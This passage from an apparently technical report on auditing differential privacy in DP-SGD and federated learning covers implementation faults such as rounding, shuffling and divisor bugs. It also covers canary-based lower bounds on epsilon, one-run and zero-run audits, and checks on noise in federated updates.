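The example run avoids the problem because a missing client counts as an update of zeros, and the program divides by 1,000 either way. If the program instead divided by the number of clients who took part, removing one client would reduce the divisor to 999 and make the noise in the average 0.1% larger. An attacker who knows all the other updates can subtract them and measure the size of the noise. With a million parameters, this measurement is accurate to about 0.07%. The cases with and without the client are then about 1.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.24 in the correct program,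 and the faulty program's epsilon is about 7. With only 100 parameters, the measurement would be accurate to about 7%, and the leak would be negligible.

Recent versions of Opacus multiply the number of records by the probability of selecting each one, round down and divide the gradient by the result. Most neighbouring datasets give the same divisor, so it leaks nothing. But differential privacy has to hold for every neighbouring pair, including datasets of 59,999 and 60,000 records, which give divisors of 299 and 300 when the selection probability is 0.5%.

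An earlier bug report on Opacus, summarised by Wang and colleagues, measured an epsilon of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the library calculated about 1.2. It found no gap on large datasets, but Wang and colleagues dispute that large datasets are safe, because the earlier tests used models with few outputs. The reported problem was more than two years old and still unpatched when Erb and Fitzsimons wrote.

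Wang and colleagues tested four published training methods, three of which build on Opacus. They compared datasets of four and five records over a single training step, with 10,000 trials for each result. All four methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows. For the three that build on Opacus, the researchers used an older version of the library that matched the methods' published descriptions, so they did not directly test the current version.

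For datasets of 60,000 images, they relied on calculation, and the guarantee they could derive was noticeably weaker than the claimed one for the three Opacus-based methods and close to it for the fourth. A weaker derived guarantee means that a leak is possible, but it proves there is one only when every record takes part in every step. Practical training uses a small random selection of records in each step, so the size of the leak there remains uncertain. The error is easy to fix in any case, because a program can divide by a fixed number chosen in advance, such as the planned number of clients.

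### Assumed and actual sampling

DP-SGD usually trains on a small batch of records at each step. Random selection improves privacy because an attacker does not know which steps used a given record. The standard calculation of epsilon assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has the same independent chance of joining each batch, so a record may appear in several batches or in none. Many programs instead shuffle the dataset and go through it in fixed-size batches, which is faster. Each record then appears once in every pass. Developers of these programs often still report the epsilon for Poisson sampling.

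In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They began with a simplified process that shuffles a list of numbers, splits it into batches of size B and publishes a noisy sum for each batch. Every number is −1 except the target, which is +1 in one dataset and 0 in its neighbour. Before noise is added, every batch sums to −B except the target's, which sums to −B + 2 in the first dataset and −B + 1 in the second. The attacker does not know which batch contains the target, so for each dataset the attack calculates how likely the outputs are for every possible position and averages the results. The ratio of the two averages gives the strongest possible evidence about which dataset produced the outputs.

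They ran this test with 101 combinations of noise, batch size and training length from two published papers, using ten million observations for each. About two-thirds showed a substantial gap between the claimed and measured epsilon. The largest gap was for a language model's settings, with a claimed epsilon of 3 and a measured epsilon of 12.7. An image model's settings had a claimed epsilon of 7.5 and a measured epsilon of 13.5, while another image model's showed almost no difference.

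The gap also appeared in actual DP-SGD training. A small network trained in batches of 100 to tell pictures of T-shirts from pictures of trousers had a claimed epsilon of 1 but a measured epsilon of about 3.5. In this test, the attacker could choose the gradients of the target and of the last record in each batch. When the attacker could choose only the target's gradient, the measured epsilon was lower than the claimed one. With batches of 1,000, the test found only small gaps, and only in some settings.

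These results show that the reported guarantees were wrong, because differential privacy has to hold against the strongest attacker. An ordinary outsider still might not be able to extract four times as much information from the published models.

Faulty shuffling makes the leak larger. Some programs shuffle only within a small part of the dataset at a time. With a claimed epsilon of 0.1, shuffling 10,000 records in groups of 1,000 gave a measured epsilon of 0.29, compared with 0.09 for a full shuffle. Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle their order, which raised the measured epsilon to 1.0. Annamalai and colleagues found this second error in 290 public code files and the correct order in about 10,800, though these files were for ordinary, non-private training.

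The epsilon of the example run does not depend on random client selection. If an operator claims a lower epsilon because the server picks clients at random, an auditor has to check the selection code as well as the noise. The assumed sampling is hard to achieve with phones that are available only at certain times.

### Random numbers and rounding

Developers often fix the seed of the random-number generator so they can repeat an experiment exactly, and the record-and-replay test needs similar control over the randomness. If the fixed seed stays in the program when real training starts, anyone who has the code can remove the noise, and statistical checks on the noise would not detect the problem.

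Rounding can also reveal information. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a noise function can produce only certain values, with gaps between them. When the program adds this noise to the true sum, some results may be possible only if a given client took part. An attacker who sees one of these results knows for certain that the client did. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) traces the attack to a 2012 paper by Ilya Mironov on Laplace noise. Researchers extended it to Gaussian noise in 2022.

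Early repairs did not always work. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes a new attack that defeated the defences in three libraries: Diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. Rounding also affects sensitivity. A computer rounds after each addition, so changing one number can alter the later rounding and move the total by more than the clipping limit. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) reports successful attacks on libraries that ignored this effect. Fu and Wang note that a more recent audit of Apple's differential-privacy framework found several vulnerabilities caused by limited precision.

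Automated checks can miss these faults. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, point out that programming languages designed to guarantee privacy rely on their built-in noise functions being correct. Comparing inputs, as the record-and-replay test does, cannot reveal a fault inside a noise function either. Sampling the function's output could reveal one in principle, but a simple classifier is unlikely to detect a pattern in the last digits.

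Whole-number noise avoids the gaps, but it needs its own privacy proof because it does not automatically have the same guarantee as ordinary Gaussian noise, as *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) warns. The time a computer takes to draw a whole-number value can also leak information about that value, according to work that Fu and Wang cite. In federated learning, an attacker exploiting rounding would need the noisy sum at full precision and almost complete knowledge of the other clients' updates. An auditor with limited time should therefore first check for errors in clipping and noise scale, which can remove nearly all the protection.

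## Testing a finished model for traces of its training data

A privacy audit tests the trained model instead of inspecting the code. The auditor attacks the model, measures how often the attack correctly identifies training data, and calculates the smallest epsilon that would allow that success rate. Because differential privacy is a property of the training process, one guess about one model proves nothing, so the auditor needs many guesses, from many training runs or about many records.

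### From an attack to a lower bound

The traditional audit has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a canary, an artificial record likely to leave a strong trace, such as a picture with the wrong label.
2. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, drawing fresh noise each time.
3. For each model, the auditor computes a score, often the loss on the canary, which measures how badly the model predicts the canary's label. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the auditor guesses that the canary was in the training data.
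4. The auditor counts the correct "yes" guesses (true positives) and the wrong ones (false positives).

Rearranging the limit that differential privacy puts on the true-positive rate (TPR) for a given false-positive rate (FPR) gives the lower bound

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The "no" guesses give a second bound of the same form, with the true-negative rate in the numerator and the false-negative rate in the denominator. The auditor can use the larger of the two. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) states both bounds for datasets that differ in one user's entire contribution, which is the comparison an auditor needs when the operator has promised to protect whole clients.

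Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and guesses that the canary was present for 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. The rates are 10% and 1%, so the point estimate of epsilon is ln 10, or 2.3. Some of that may be luck, so the auditor replaces the measured rates with the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate plausible given the counts. Most auditors use Clopper-Pearson limits, which come from the exact binomial distribution. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, divide the permitted error equally between the two rates, so 95% confidence overall requires 97.5% for each. The limits here are 8.2% and 1.8%, which give a lower bound of about 1.5 and so refute a claimed epsilon of 1.

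The number of trials limits how high a lower bound on epsilon an auditor can prove with any attack. Even if the attack is right in all 2,000 trials, the auditor cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 0.37%, so the lower bound is only about 5.6. Ten times as many trials would raise it by 2.3. Proving that epsilon exceeds 10 would take about 81,000 trials on each side, with the attack right every time.

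The table shows the same calculation for the example run, where the operator promised a noise multiplier of 4.22. The calculation assumes the best possible attack, in which the canary is an artificial client and the attacker has access to every intermediate model.

| Actual noise multiplier | Actual epsilon | "Yes" guesses with canary | "Yes" guesses without | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
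| 4.22 | 1 | 18 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.54 | 3 | 47 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.54 | 10 | 320 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 0 | no finite value | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 5.6 |

An operator who used a multiplier of 1.54 would pass, although the true epsilon is three times the promised one.

The auditor can prove more from the same counts by assuming that the noise is Gaussian. Each pair of error rates then corresponds to a distance μ between two bell curves:

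μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where FNR is the false-negative rate, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and both rates are set to their upper limits. The promised distance in the example run is 1/4.22, or 0.24. With a multiplier of 0.54, the audit would prove a distance of at least 1.54, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 8 instead of 2.8. With a multiplier of 1.54, the bound would rise to about 1.2, just enough to refute the claim.

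Many auditors try several thresholds and report the one that gives the highest bound. This is invalid without a correction, because that bound may be high by chance. Dorseuil and colleagues reanalysed earlier audits and found that the uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical epsilon up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. An inflated bound can lead an auditor to accuse an honest operator. Auditors can avoid this error by choosing the threshold on a separate set of models, or by fixing a list of thresholds in advance and dividing the permitted error among them. With ten thresholds, the bound of 1.5 in the worked example would fall to about 1.2.

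### The bug in backpropagation clipping

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this procedure to find an error in the open-source implementation of backpropagation clipping, a private training method that limits the signals passing through each layer of a neural network. The method's developers had reported a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 10⁻⁵.

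The canary was a digit image with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The researchers chose it from 25 candidate images, training 1,000 models for each. They then used another 2,000 models to choose a loss threshold of 2.64. They discarded all these models before the final test so that the selection could not bias the result.

The final test used 100,000 models trained with the canary and 100,000 trained without it. The loss fell below the threshold for 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second. Using confidence bounds with less than a one in ten billion chance of error, the true-positive rate was at least 4.49% and the false-positive rate at most 0.274%. Epsilon was therefore above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value.

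The noise was 4,096 times too small because the program divided the declared sensitivity by the batch size of 4,096, even though the gradients it clipped had already been divided by the batch size. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar errors. They also suggest checking that the length of a batch's gradient never exceeds the batch size times the declared sensitivity. It did in this program, so the check would have caught the error without an attack. The developers acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate.

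An audit can reveal a fault without measuring its full size. One test with a single mislabelled image showed that epsilon was at least 2.79, but noise 4,096 times too small allows a far higher worst-case epsilon.

The whole project took more than 250,000 models and 50 hours on eight graphics processors. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight processor-hours, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. Even 1,000 runs are impractical for most federated training. An auditor of the example run could not ask 100,000 people to take part 1,000 times. The auditor could repeat the training with simulated clients, but like a code test, this would cover only the program the auditor has.

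### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Auditors rarely know in advance how many trials they need. Testing the results after each trial and stopping at the first significant one makes false alarms more likely. In *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) simulated an analyst who repeated a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every observation. Within 200 observations, the analyst had raised a false alarm in about 24% of simulations, and this rate approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

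Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025), the auditor keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. Each trial produces two outputs, one with the canary and one without. The auditor multiplies the total by a number above 1 if the outputs' scores differ by more than the claimed guarantee allows on average, and by a number of 1 or less otherwise. If the claim is true, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every trial and reject the claim as soon as it reaches 20.

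This reduced the number of samples needed to detect faulty mechanisms from 50,000 to a few hundred, and it detected violations in DP-SGD before a single training run had finished. Kutta and colleagues' method tests the whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives instead of one pair of epsilon and delta. In tests with small epsilons, it needed roughly 10% to 25% of the samples that González and colleagues reported, though Kutta and colleagues caution that it will not always be more efficient.

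Early stopping saves the most samples when the fault is large. If the noise is only slightly too small, evidence accumulates slowly and the auditor still needs many samples.

### Many canaries in a single run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in one training run instead of many training runs. The auditor prepares the canaries and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

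If delta is zero, differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for an epsilon of 1. The auditor cannot treat the guesses as independent trials, because they all depend on the same model. Steinke and colleagues prove that the total number of correct guesses still obeys the same limit as independent tosses of a coin with a 73% chance of heads, apart from a small correction for delta. The proof relies on each canary having been included or left out by its own independent coin toss. With 1,000 guesses, an epsilon of 1 allows 731 correct ones on average, and about 755 would refute a claimed epsilon of 1 with 95% confidence.

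Making fewer guesses can raise the lower bound on epsilon. Suppose the operator of the example run used a noise multiplier of 0.54, for a true epsilon of 10, and an auditor with 1,000 canaries had the best possible attack. If the auditor guessed about all of them, 82% of the guesses would be correct and the lower bound would be about 1.4. If the auditor guessed only about the 100 with the most extreme scores, about 99% would be correct and the bound would be about 3.

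Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a model that classifies small colour images. They used 50,000 training images, including 5,000 canaries, each designed to affect a different single parameter of the model. With access to every intermediate model, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8. An operator who promised an epsilon of 4 but delivered 8 would therefore pass, because the lower bound of 3.5 is below 4. The canaries reduced accuracy from 78% to 76% at an epsilon of 8.

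The bounds are loose partly because the proof covers every possible private algorithm, including ones that occasionally reveal many canaries at once, which Gaussian noise does not do. In an idealised test with Gaussian noise and a true epsilon of 4.38, the best bound was 2.675, even though 1,439 of 1,510 guesses were correct.

Later methods use more information about the algorithm or the scores. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin toss as a message sent through a noisy channel and obtains tighter bounds. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first paper's tight results hold only when the guesses are independent. Its own method allows dependent guesses and accounts for the auditor picking the highest and lowest scores, which behave differently statistically from typical ones. Its bounds closely match the true epsilon for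 several standard mechanisms, including Gaussian noise with random sampling.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, estimate epsilon from the scores themselves rather than from yes-or-no guesses. At each training step, they measure how far the noisy gradient points in the direction of a canary's gradient, and they add up these measurements over the whole run. The totals approximately follow one bell curve for the canaries that took part and another for those that did not. The distance between the curves and their widths determine epsilon. For DP-SGD with a theoretical epsilon of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues' method and 4.7 for another earlier one-run method. The method also works for DP-FTRL. It requires the noisy gradient from every step, and it assumes that the other training data contributes almost nothing in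 the canaries' directions.

One-run audits can have the same selection problem as audits with many runs. Dorseuil and colleagues found that auditors often try several values for the number of guesses and report the one that gives the highest bound. The remedies are the same, such as using a random half of the canaries to choose the number of guesses and the other half to calculate the bound.

### Auditing a model that already exists

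If nobody planted canaries, the auditor can still compare records known to have been in the training data with records known to have been left out. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case that needs only the model's responses and the two sets of records, without retraining or access to the training process.

The main problem is that the known training records and the other records may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the training records are books published before 2020 and the others are books published after 2023. An attacker can separate them by vocabulary alone, so even a model that had learned nothing from either set would appear to leak. Such differences arise only by chance when an auditor randomly chooses the canaries, but without that random choice the auditor has to estimate and remove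 them.

Cebere and colleagues train a separate classifier to estimate each record's propensity score, which is the probability, based only on the record's content, that it was in the training set. The classifier must not use the audited model's outputs, because correcting the audit would then also remove real leakage. Cebere and colleagues propose two ways to make this correction.

The simpler correction subtracts the largest advantage that content alone could give. If all propensity scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, content can change the odds by a factor of up to four, so the auditor subtracts ln 4, or 1.39, from the bound on epsilon. This subtracts more than necessary when most scores are close to 0.5.

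The sharper correction handles each record separately by randomly discarding guesses that were easy to make from content. In the version for Gaussian noise, the auditor always keeps a guess about a record with a score of 0.5, but keeps only one in four at 0.8 and about one in 99 at 0.99. The auditor then analyses the remaining correct guesses much as in a one-run audit.

The correction made a large difference for GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers trained further on Wikipedia text. They used text from another model as the non-training records. The table gives lower bounds on μ, the distance between the two bell curves. For the promised noise in the example run, μ is 0.24.

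| Passes through the training data | Uncorrected bound on μ | Corrected bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

The ranges come from six ways of estimating the propensity scores. The rise over time is good evidence of real leakage, because the two sets of text stayed the same while the model memorised more.

These models had no privacy noise. The audit would have refuted a promise as strong as the example run's after 150 training passes, but not after 37. It found even less leakage in an image model where training changed only the last layer, with corrected bounds between 0.03 and 0.08. A model can therefore leak very little about ordinary records even if the operator added no noise.

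The method depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor knows for certain which records were in the training data and which were not.
- The records are independent draws from their two groups.
- The groups overlap, so that content alone does not reveal which group a record came from.
- The propensity scores do not understate how much content reveals. Overstating it is safe and only weakens the bound.

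Comparison records can be too easy to distinguish from training records. One earlier study used emails from the company Enron as training records and a separate collection of spam as the comparison. Classifiers told the two apart almost perfectly, and the corrected bound was zero. Realistic synthetic images were also unsuitable for comparison because the software that generated them left subtle traces. Even an official test set can be unsuitable. In a collection of wildlife photographs, classifiers could often distinguish test images from training images. The collection also contained near-identical photographs of the same animal, which can hide memorisation because the model may respond to an unused image much as it does to a training image.

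Auditors cannot prove that their propensity scores are accurate, but they can publish the scores so that others can look for differences the auditors missed. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) states that every audit of this kind needs assumptions about the data. Its audit tests a narrower guarantee, which protects only a record's label, and can use earlier versions of the model to generate plausible alternative labels.

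In federated learning the clients hold the training data, so an outside auditor would need volunteers who can prove they took part and similar people who did not. Records from the same phone or hospital are also related to each other, which conflicts with the assumption that records are independent. To test a privacy promise that covers whole clients, the auditor would have to treat each client as one observation, which leaves a much smaller sample.

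### What a negative result leaves open

When an audit finds no violation, the noise may be correct, the attack may be weak or the sample may be too small. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their own canary had failed, the program could still have leaked other records. An audit's confidence level limits the risk of flagging a correct program as faulty, but not the risk of missing a faulty one. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write, in their survey of auditing, that finding no violation can assure programmers that the guarantee holds at some level of confidence.

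*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that an audit provides only a lower bound on epsilon because epsilon describes the worst case over all datasets, canaries and possible results, and an auditor can try only some of them. The paper also raises the possibility that the true epsilon of DP-SGD is much smaller than current theory can prove. A low audit result would then partly reflect stronger privacy than the theory can prove, but the auditor cannot tell how much of the gap between the audited and proven values comes from a weak attack.

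An auditor with only the final model can detect much less than one with every intermediate model. In the final model of the example run, the noise from all 100 rounds is added together, which makes it ten times as large as the noise from one round. Suppose the operator used a multiplier of 0.54 and later updates neither strengthened nor weakened the trace of an earlier client. The noise hiding that client would have an effective multiplier of 5.4, more than the promised 4.22. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best attack would identify 1.6% of participants from the final model, compared with 32% from all the intermediate models. An auditor with only the final model therefore could not detect the violation, even though the promise was meant to hold against someone who sees every round.

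When Steinke and colleagues inserted ordinary images as canaries and used only the final model, adding more training data made the bounds much looser. Using too many canaries also loosened them, perhaps because the model could not memorise them all. *UniAud* (2025) warns that such one-run audits may understate the actual risk. Annamalai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no audit of DP-SGD was at once efficient, close to the true epsilon and able to test the complete program without modifying it. Agrawal and colleagues have since narrowed the gap to the theoretical epsilon, but only with access to every noisy gradient.

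Better attacks cannot remove all of these limits. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) studied a verifier who can run an algorithm on chosen inputs but cannot see inside it. They proved that if this verifier can check a privacy guarantee efficiently, an attacker can also break it efficiently by distinguishing two databases. Checking the strong guarantees people usually want takes an infeasible number of runs, even if the operator supplies an untrusted description of the algorithm. They conclude that the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the operator must provide more information or access.

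*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that for pure differential privacy, where delta is zero, no general procedure can reliably even disprove the guarantee if the mechanism is unknown. A violation may appear only in an extremely rare output, which no fixed number of trials is sure to produce. Audits can still catch particular faults, as in the backpropagation-clipping case.

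### What to arrange before training

The strongest audits must be planned before training, because nobody can add random canaries to a finished run. The auditor should create the canaries, toss the coins that decide which ones are included, and keep the results secret from the operator until the model is final. An operator who could recognise the canaries could remove them or add extra noise to protect them. An operator who knew which records were held back could also train on those, making the two groups harder to tell apart. If the privacy guarantee covers whole clients, the canaries must be artificial clients rather than single records.

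The operator also has to save the noisy sum from every round, since this is the federated equivalent of the noisy gradient that the sharpest one-run method needs from every step. The guarantee already covers these sums, so giving them to the auditor does not weaken it. Both sides should agree in advance on the definition of neighbouring datasets, the confidence level, the number of canaries and how the auditor will choose the number of guesses.

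Even without artificial canaries, the operator could recruit more clients than the run needs, get their consent to later testing, and choose at random which ones to leave out. The included and excluded clients would then differ only by chance. The auditor could use a one-run analysis without estimating propensity scores, provided the operator kept the excluded clients' data out of the training.

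## Checking the updates and checkpoints of a federated run

Besides the final model, a federated run produces the clients' updates, a noisy sum in each round, and successive versions of the model, called checkpoints. In a large model, the noise vector has a much larger norm than the updates it hides, so an auditor with this evidence can measure the noise directly. An auditor who also plants artificial clients can estimate epsilon from the traces those clients leave.

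### Measuring the length of the noise

If each of the d entries of a noise vector has a standard deviation of s, the vector's squared length has an average of s²d and a standard deviation of s²√(2d). With a million parameters, the standard deviation is 0.14% of the average for the squared length and 0.07% for the length. The auditor can therefore predict the length of the promised noise almost exactly without knowing any of its values.

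Clipping limits the length of the true updates. The table compares the two lengths in the example run with distributed noise.

| What the auditor measures | Length of promised noise | Greatest length of true updates | Length of noise after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client's update | 133 | 1 | 0 if the client adds no noise |
| One round's sum | 4,220 | 1,000 | 2,980 if half the shares are missing |
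| Total of all 100 sums | 42,200 | 100,000 | 41,990 if one round has no noise |

The test is almost exact for a single update. *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which clients add noise to their own updates and the server checks each one. The server accepts an update if its squared length is between s²d − 3s²√(2d) and s²d + 3s²√(2d), and otherwise replaces it with zeros. For one client's share in the example run, the accepted lengths would run from 133.2 to 133.7, and about three in 1,000 honest updates would fail. The test works only if noise dominates the update, so Xiang and colleagues have each client train on only 8 or 16 records at a time.

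An auditor who doesn't have the noisy sums can recover them from checkpoints. In the example run, subtracting one checkpoint from the next and multiplying the difference by 1,000 gives the noisy sum.

To measure the noise in a change to the model, an auditor needs the server's exact update rule. Many servers multiply the average by a learning rate. If the auditor doesn't know that rate, a run with half the noise and twice the learning rate looks much like an honest one. Other servers use momentum, which adds part of the previous change to each new one. Andrew and colleagues used a server learning rate of 0.56 and a momentum of 0.9 in their main experiment, so each change included 0.9 times the previous one. An auditor who didn't subtract that part would measure the noise as about 2.3 times its true length, enough to hide the loss of 81% of its variance. Their clip norm also varied between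 rounds, and the noise varied with it, so an auditor would need the clip norm for every round.

Even with the right rule, the auditor does not know the length of the true sum of the updates. In a million dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to that sum, so their squared lengths add. In the example run, a round with all its noise has a total length of about 4,220 if the updates cancel out, and √(4,220² + 1,000²), or about 4,337, if every client sends the same full-length update. If the updates are all the same, about 60 clients could omit their noise shares before the total fell below this range, though that would raise epsilon only to about 1.03. If half the shares were missing, the length would be at most about 3,150, which is too short for a round with all its noise.

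In most training, the true sum is probably much shorter than its maximum length. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of canaries left out of an image model's training with 500 simulations that contained only noise. The two matched except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores, so the real training data added nothing measurable in the canaries' directions. Small models are harder to test because the promised noise can be shorter than the longest possible sum. With 10,000 parameters, the noise would have a length of only 422.

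DP-FTRL needs a different calculation because its noise is correlated between rounds. In the simple form with λ = 0.9, the auditor can check two numbers. Each round's noise should be about 1.35 times as long as a single draw, and the noise vectors from consecutive rounds should point in partly opposite directions, with the cosine of the angle between them about −0.5.

### Noise of the right length that hides nothing

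Any vector of the right length passes the size test, including one the operator chose in advance and can subtract. Xiang and colleagues therefore add a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the entries with the required bell curve. With a million entries and their 5% threshold, the proportion of entries below any value may differ from the bell curve's by at most about 0.14 percentage points. A vector whose entries are all 4.22 or −4.22 has the right length but fails this test.

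The order of the entries does not affect the test result, so a fixed list of numbers with a bell-shaped distribution still passes. If the operator adds the same list in every round, comparing rounds will reveal the repetition. Two independent noise vectors of this size have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, and the true sums could raise it to about 0.05 at most. Repeated noise would give a cosine close to 1.

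None of these tests can detect whether the operator has kept the seed used to generate the noise. To check whether the operator drew the right noise values, an auditor has to recompute them from a record of the run.

Under secure aggregation, the auditor cannot trace a noise shortfall to particular clients. Inspecting individual updates would identify those clients but also expose the honest ones, whose own shares of the noise barely protect them. Cryptography can avoid part of this conflict. Fu and Wang's encrypted distribution test works on the combined noise as well as on each party's share.

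*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a check that uses fewer resources, for a system in which servers generate the noise. Each server's noise should have half the total variance. To check one server, another draws noise from the same distribution, and the test compares the combined noise with a normal distribution that has the full variance. This keeps the original values private. The check is mainly meant to catch a server that ruins the model with excessive noise, but missing noise would also give the combined noise the wrong distribution.

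### Canary clients

The size test measures noise but not how well an attacker could detect a client. Andrew and colleagues estimate that directly by planting canary clients, which take part in training like real clients but send random vectors instead of trained updates. Their basic method needs only one training run and the final model:

1. For each canary, the auditor draws a random direction in the space of model parameters, with every direction equally likely.
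2. Whenever the server selects the canary, it sends a vector in that direction with a length equal to the clip norm.
3. After training, the auditor computes the cosine between each canary's vector and the final model.
4. The auditor fits a bell curve to these cosines, using their mean and standard deviation.
5. The auditor compares this curve with the one for canaries that did not take part, and calculates the epsilon that corresponds to the difference between them.

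The second curve requires no measurements. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any vector chosen independently of it, and the cosine of the angle between them closely follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Canary vectors are also nearly perpendicular to each other and to the real updates, so a thousand of them give a thousand almost separate measurements in a single run.

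The method recovers the noise multiplier from one noisy sum in the example run. The sum has a length of about 4,220 and contains each canary's vector of length 1, so the average cosine is about 1/4,220, or 0.00024. Without the canary, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.001. The curves are therefore 0.24 standard deviations apart, or 1/4.22, which gives a multiplier of 4.22. With a multiplier of 1.54, they would be 0.65 apart. With 1,000 canaries, the average is accurate to about 0.03 standard deviations, so the auditor could easily tell the two multipliers apart.

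Andrew and colleagues simulated single noisy sums 50 times for each setting. The table shows the average estimate and its standard deviation.

| True epsilon | 10,000 parameters, 100 canaries | 1,000,000 parameters, 1,000 canaries | 10,000,000 parameters, about 3,160 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 ± 0.41 | 0.99 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.07 |
| 3 | 3.00 ± 0.46 | 2.96 ± 0.15 | 3.00 ± 0.08 |
| 10 | 9.89 ± 0.71 | 10.0 ± 0.23 | 10.0 ± 0.10 |

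If an operator promised an epsilon of 1 but delivered 3, the discrepancy would be clear in a model with a million parameters, but the traditional audit with 2,000 training runs would miss it.

Andrew and colleagues stress that the estimate is not a strict bound. They prove that it approaches the true epsilon of a single noisy sum as the number of parameters, d, grows, provided the length of the true sum stays small compared with √d. For a full training run, it measures only how well this particular attack works.

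The method treats the other clients' updates as noise, so its estimate is too low when the true sum is long. Suppose the operator of the example run used a multiplier of 0.54 and every client sent the same full-length update. The sum would be about twice as long as the noise alone, and the estimate would be about 4.2 instead of 10. An attacker who knew the other updates could subtract them, and then only the noise would hide the remaining client's update.

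Agrawal and colleagues instead provide a 95% lower bound, which is valid if the canary scores follow normal distributions. They tested it by introducing common errors into DP-SGD runs with a claimed epsilon of 8.

| Error | True epsilon | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many training steps, with the same noise | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Records selected twice as often as the accounting assumed | 18.9 | 16.2 |
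| Noise calculated for half the actual clip norm | 22.0 | 15.8 |

The bound exceeded 8 for all three errors. The original one-run method detected none of them, and a later one detected two.

Canary clients suit federated learning because they work under secure aggregation and require no knowledge of the participants' data. Andrew and colleagues suggest turning a small fraction of real clients into canaries, so that the server selects them in the usual way. In their word-prediction experiment, adding 1,000 canaries to 341,000 real clients reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Their canaries send vectors of exactly the permitted length, so they would not reveal that an operator had loosened the clipping. A canary that sends a longer vector would reveal this, because the program would not shorten the vector enough.

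For an attacker who has all the checkpoints but does not know when a canary took part, Andrew and colleagues use the canary's highest cosine with any round's change to the model. They also compute this maximum for 1,000 canaries that never take part, to see how high it gets by chance. Their epsilon estimates were 382 and 89 for calculated values of 300 and 100, but only 2.7 for 30. The example run has about 18 times as much noise as the last case, so chance variation would hide a canary's effect on the maximum. An auditor who planted the canaries knows their rounds and can avoid this problem by checking each canary only against its own round. For DP-FTRL, Agrawal and colleagues combine the evidence from all rounds, weighted to suit the correlated noise, and report better results than with the maximum.

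### CANIFE: testing one round at a time

A dishonest participant may be unable to send an arbitrary vector if secure software on the device computes the update. Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022), in *CANIFE*, measured what such a participant could achieve by choosing only its training data. Their audit has five steps:

1. The auditor pauses training and simulates clients using public data similar to the participants' data.
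2. The auditor adjusts an artificial record, such as the pixels of an image, until its update is at least as long as the clip norm and nearly perpendicular to the simulated clients' updates.
3. The server runs 100 trial rounds with different clients but does not change the model. The canary has a 50% chance of joining each round.
4. For each trial, the auditor multiplies the noisy sum by the canary's update, entry by entry, and adds up the products. With a clip norm of 1, this score centres on 1 if the canary took part and on 0 if it did not.
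5. The auditor converts the error rates of the best threshold into an epsilon for that round, as in an ordinary audit. From this the auditor infers a noise level and calculates the privacy loss up to the next test.

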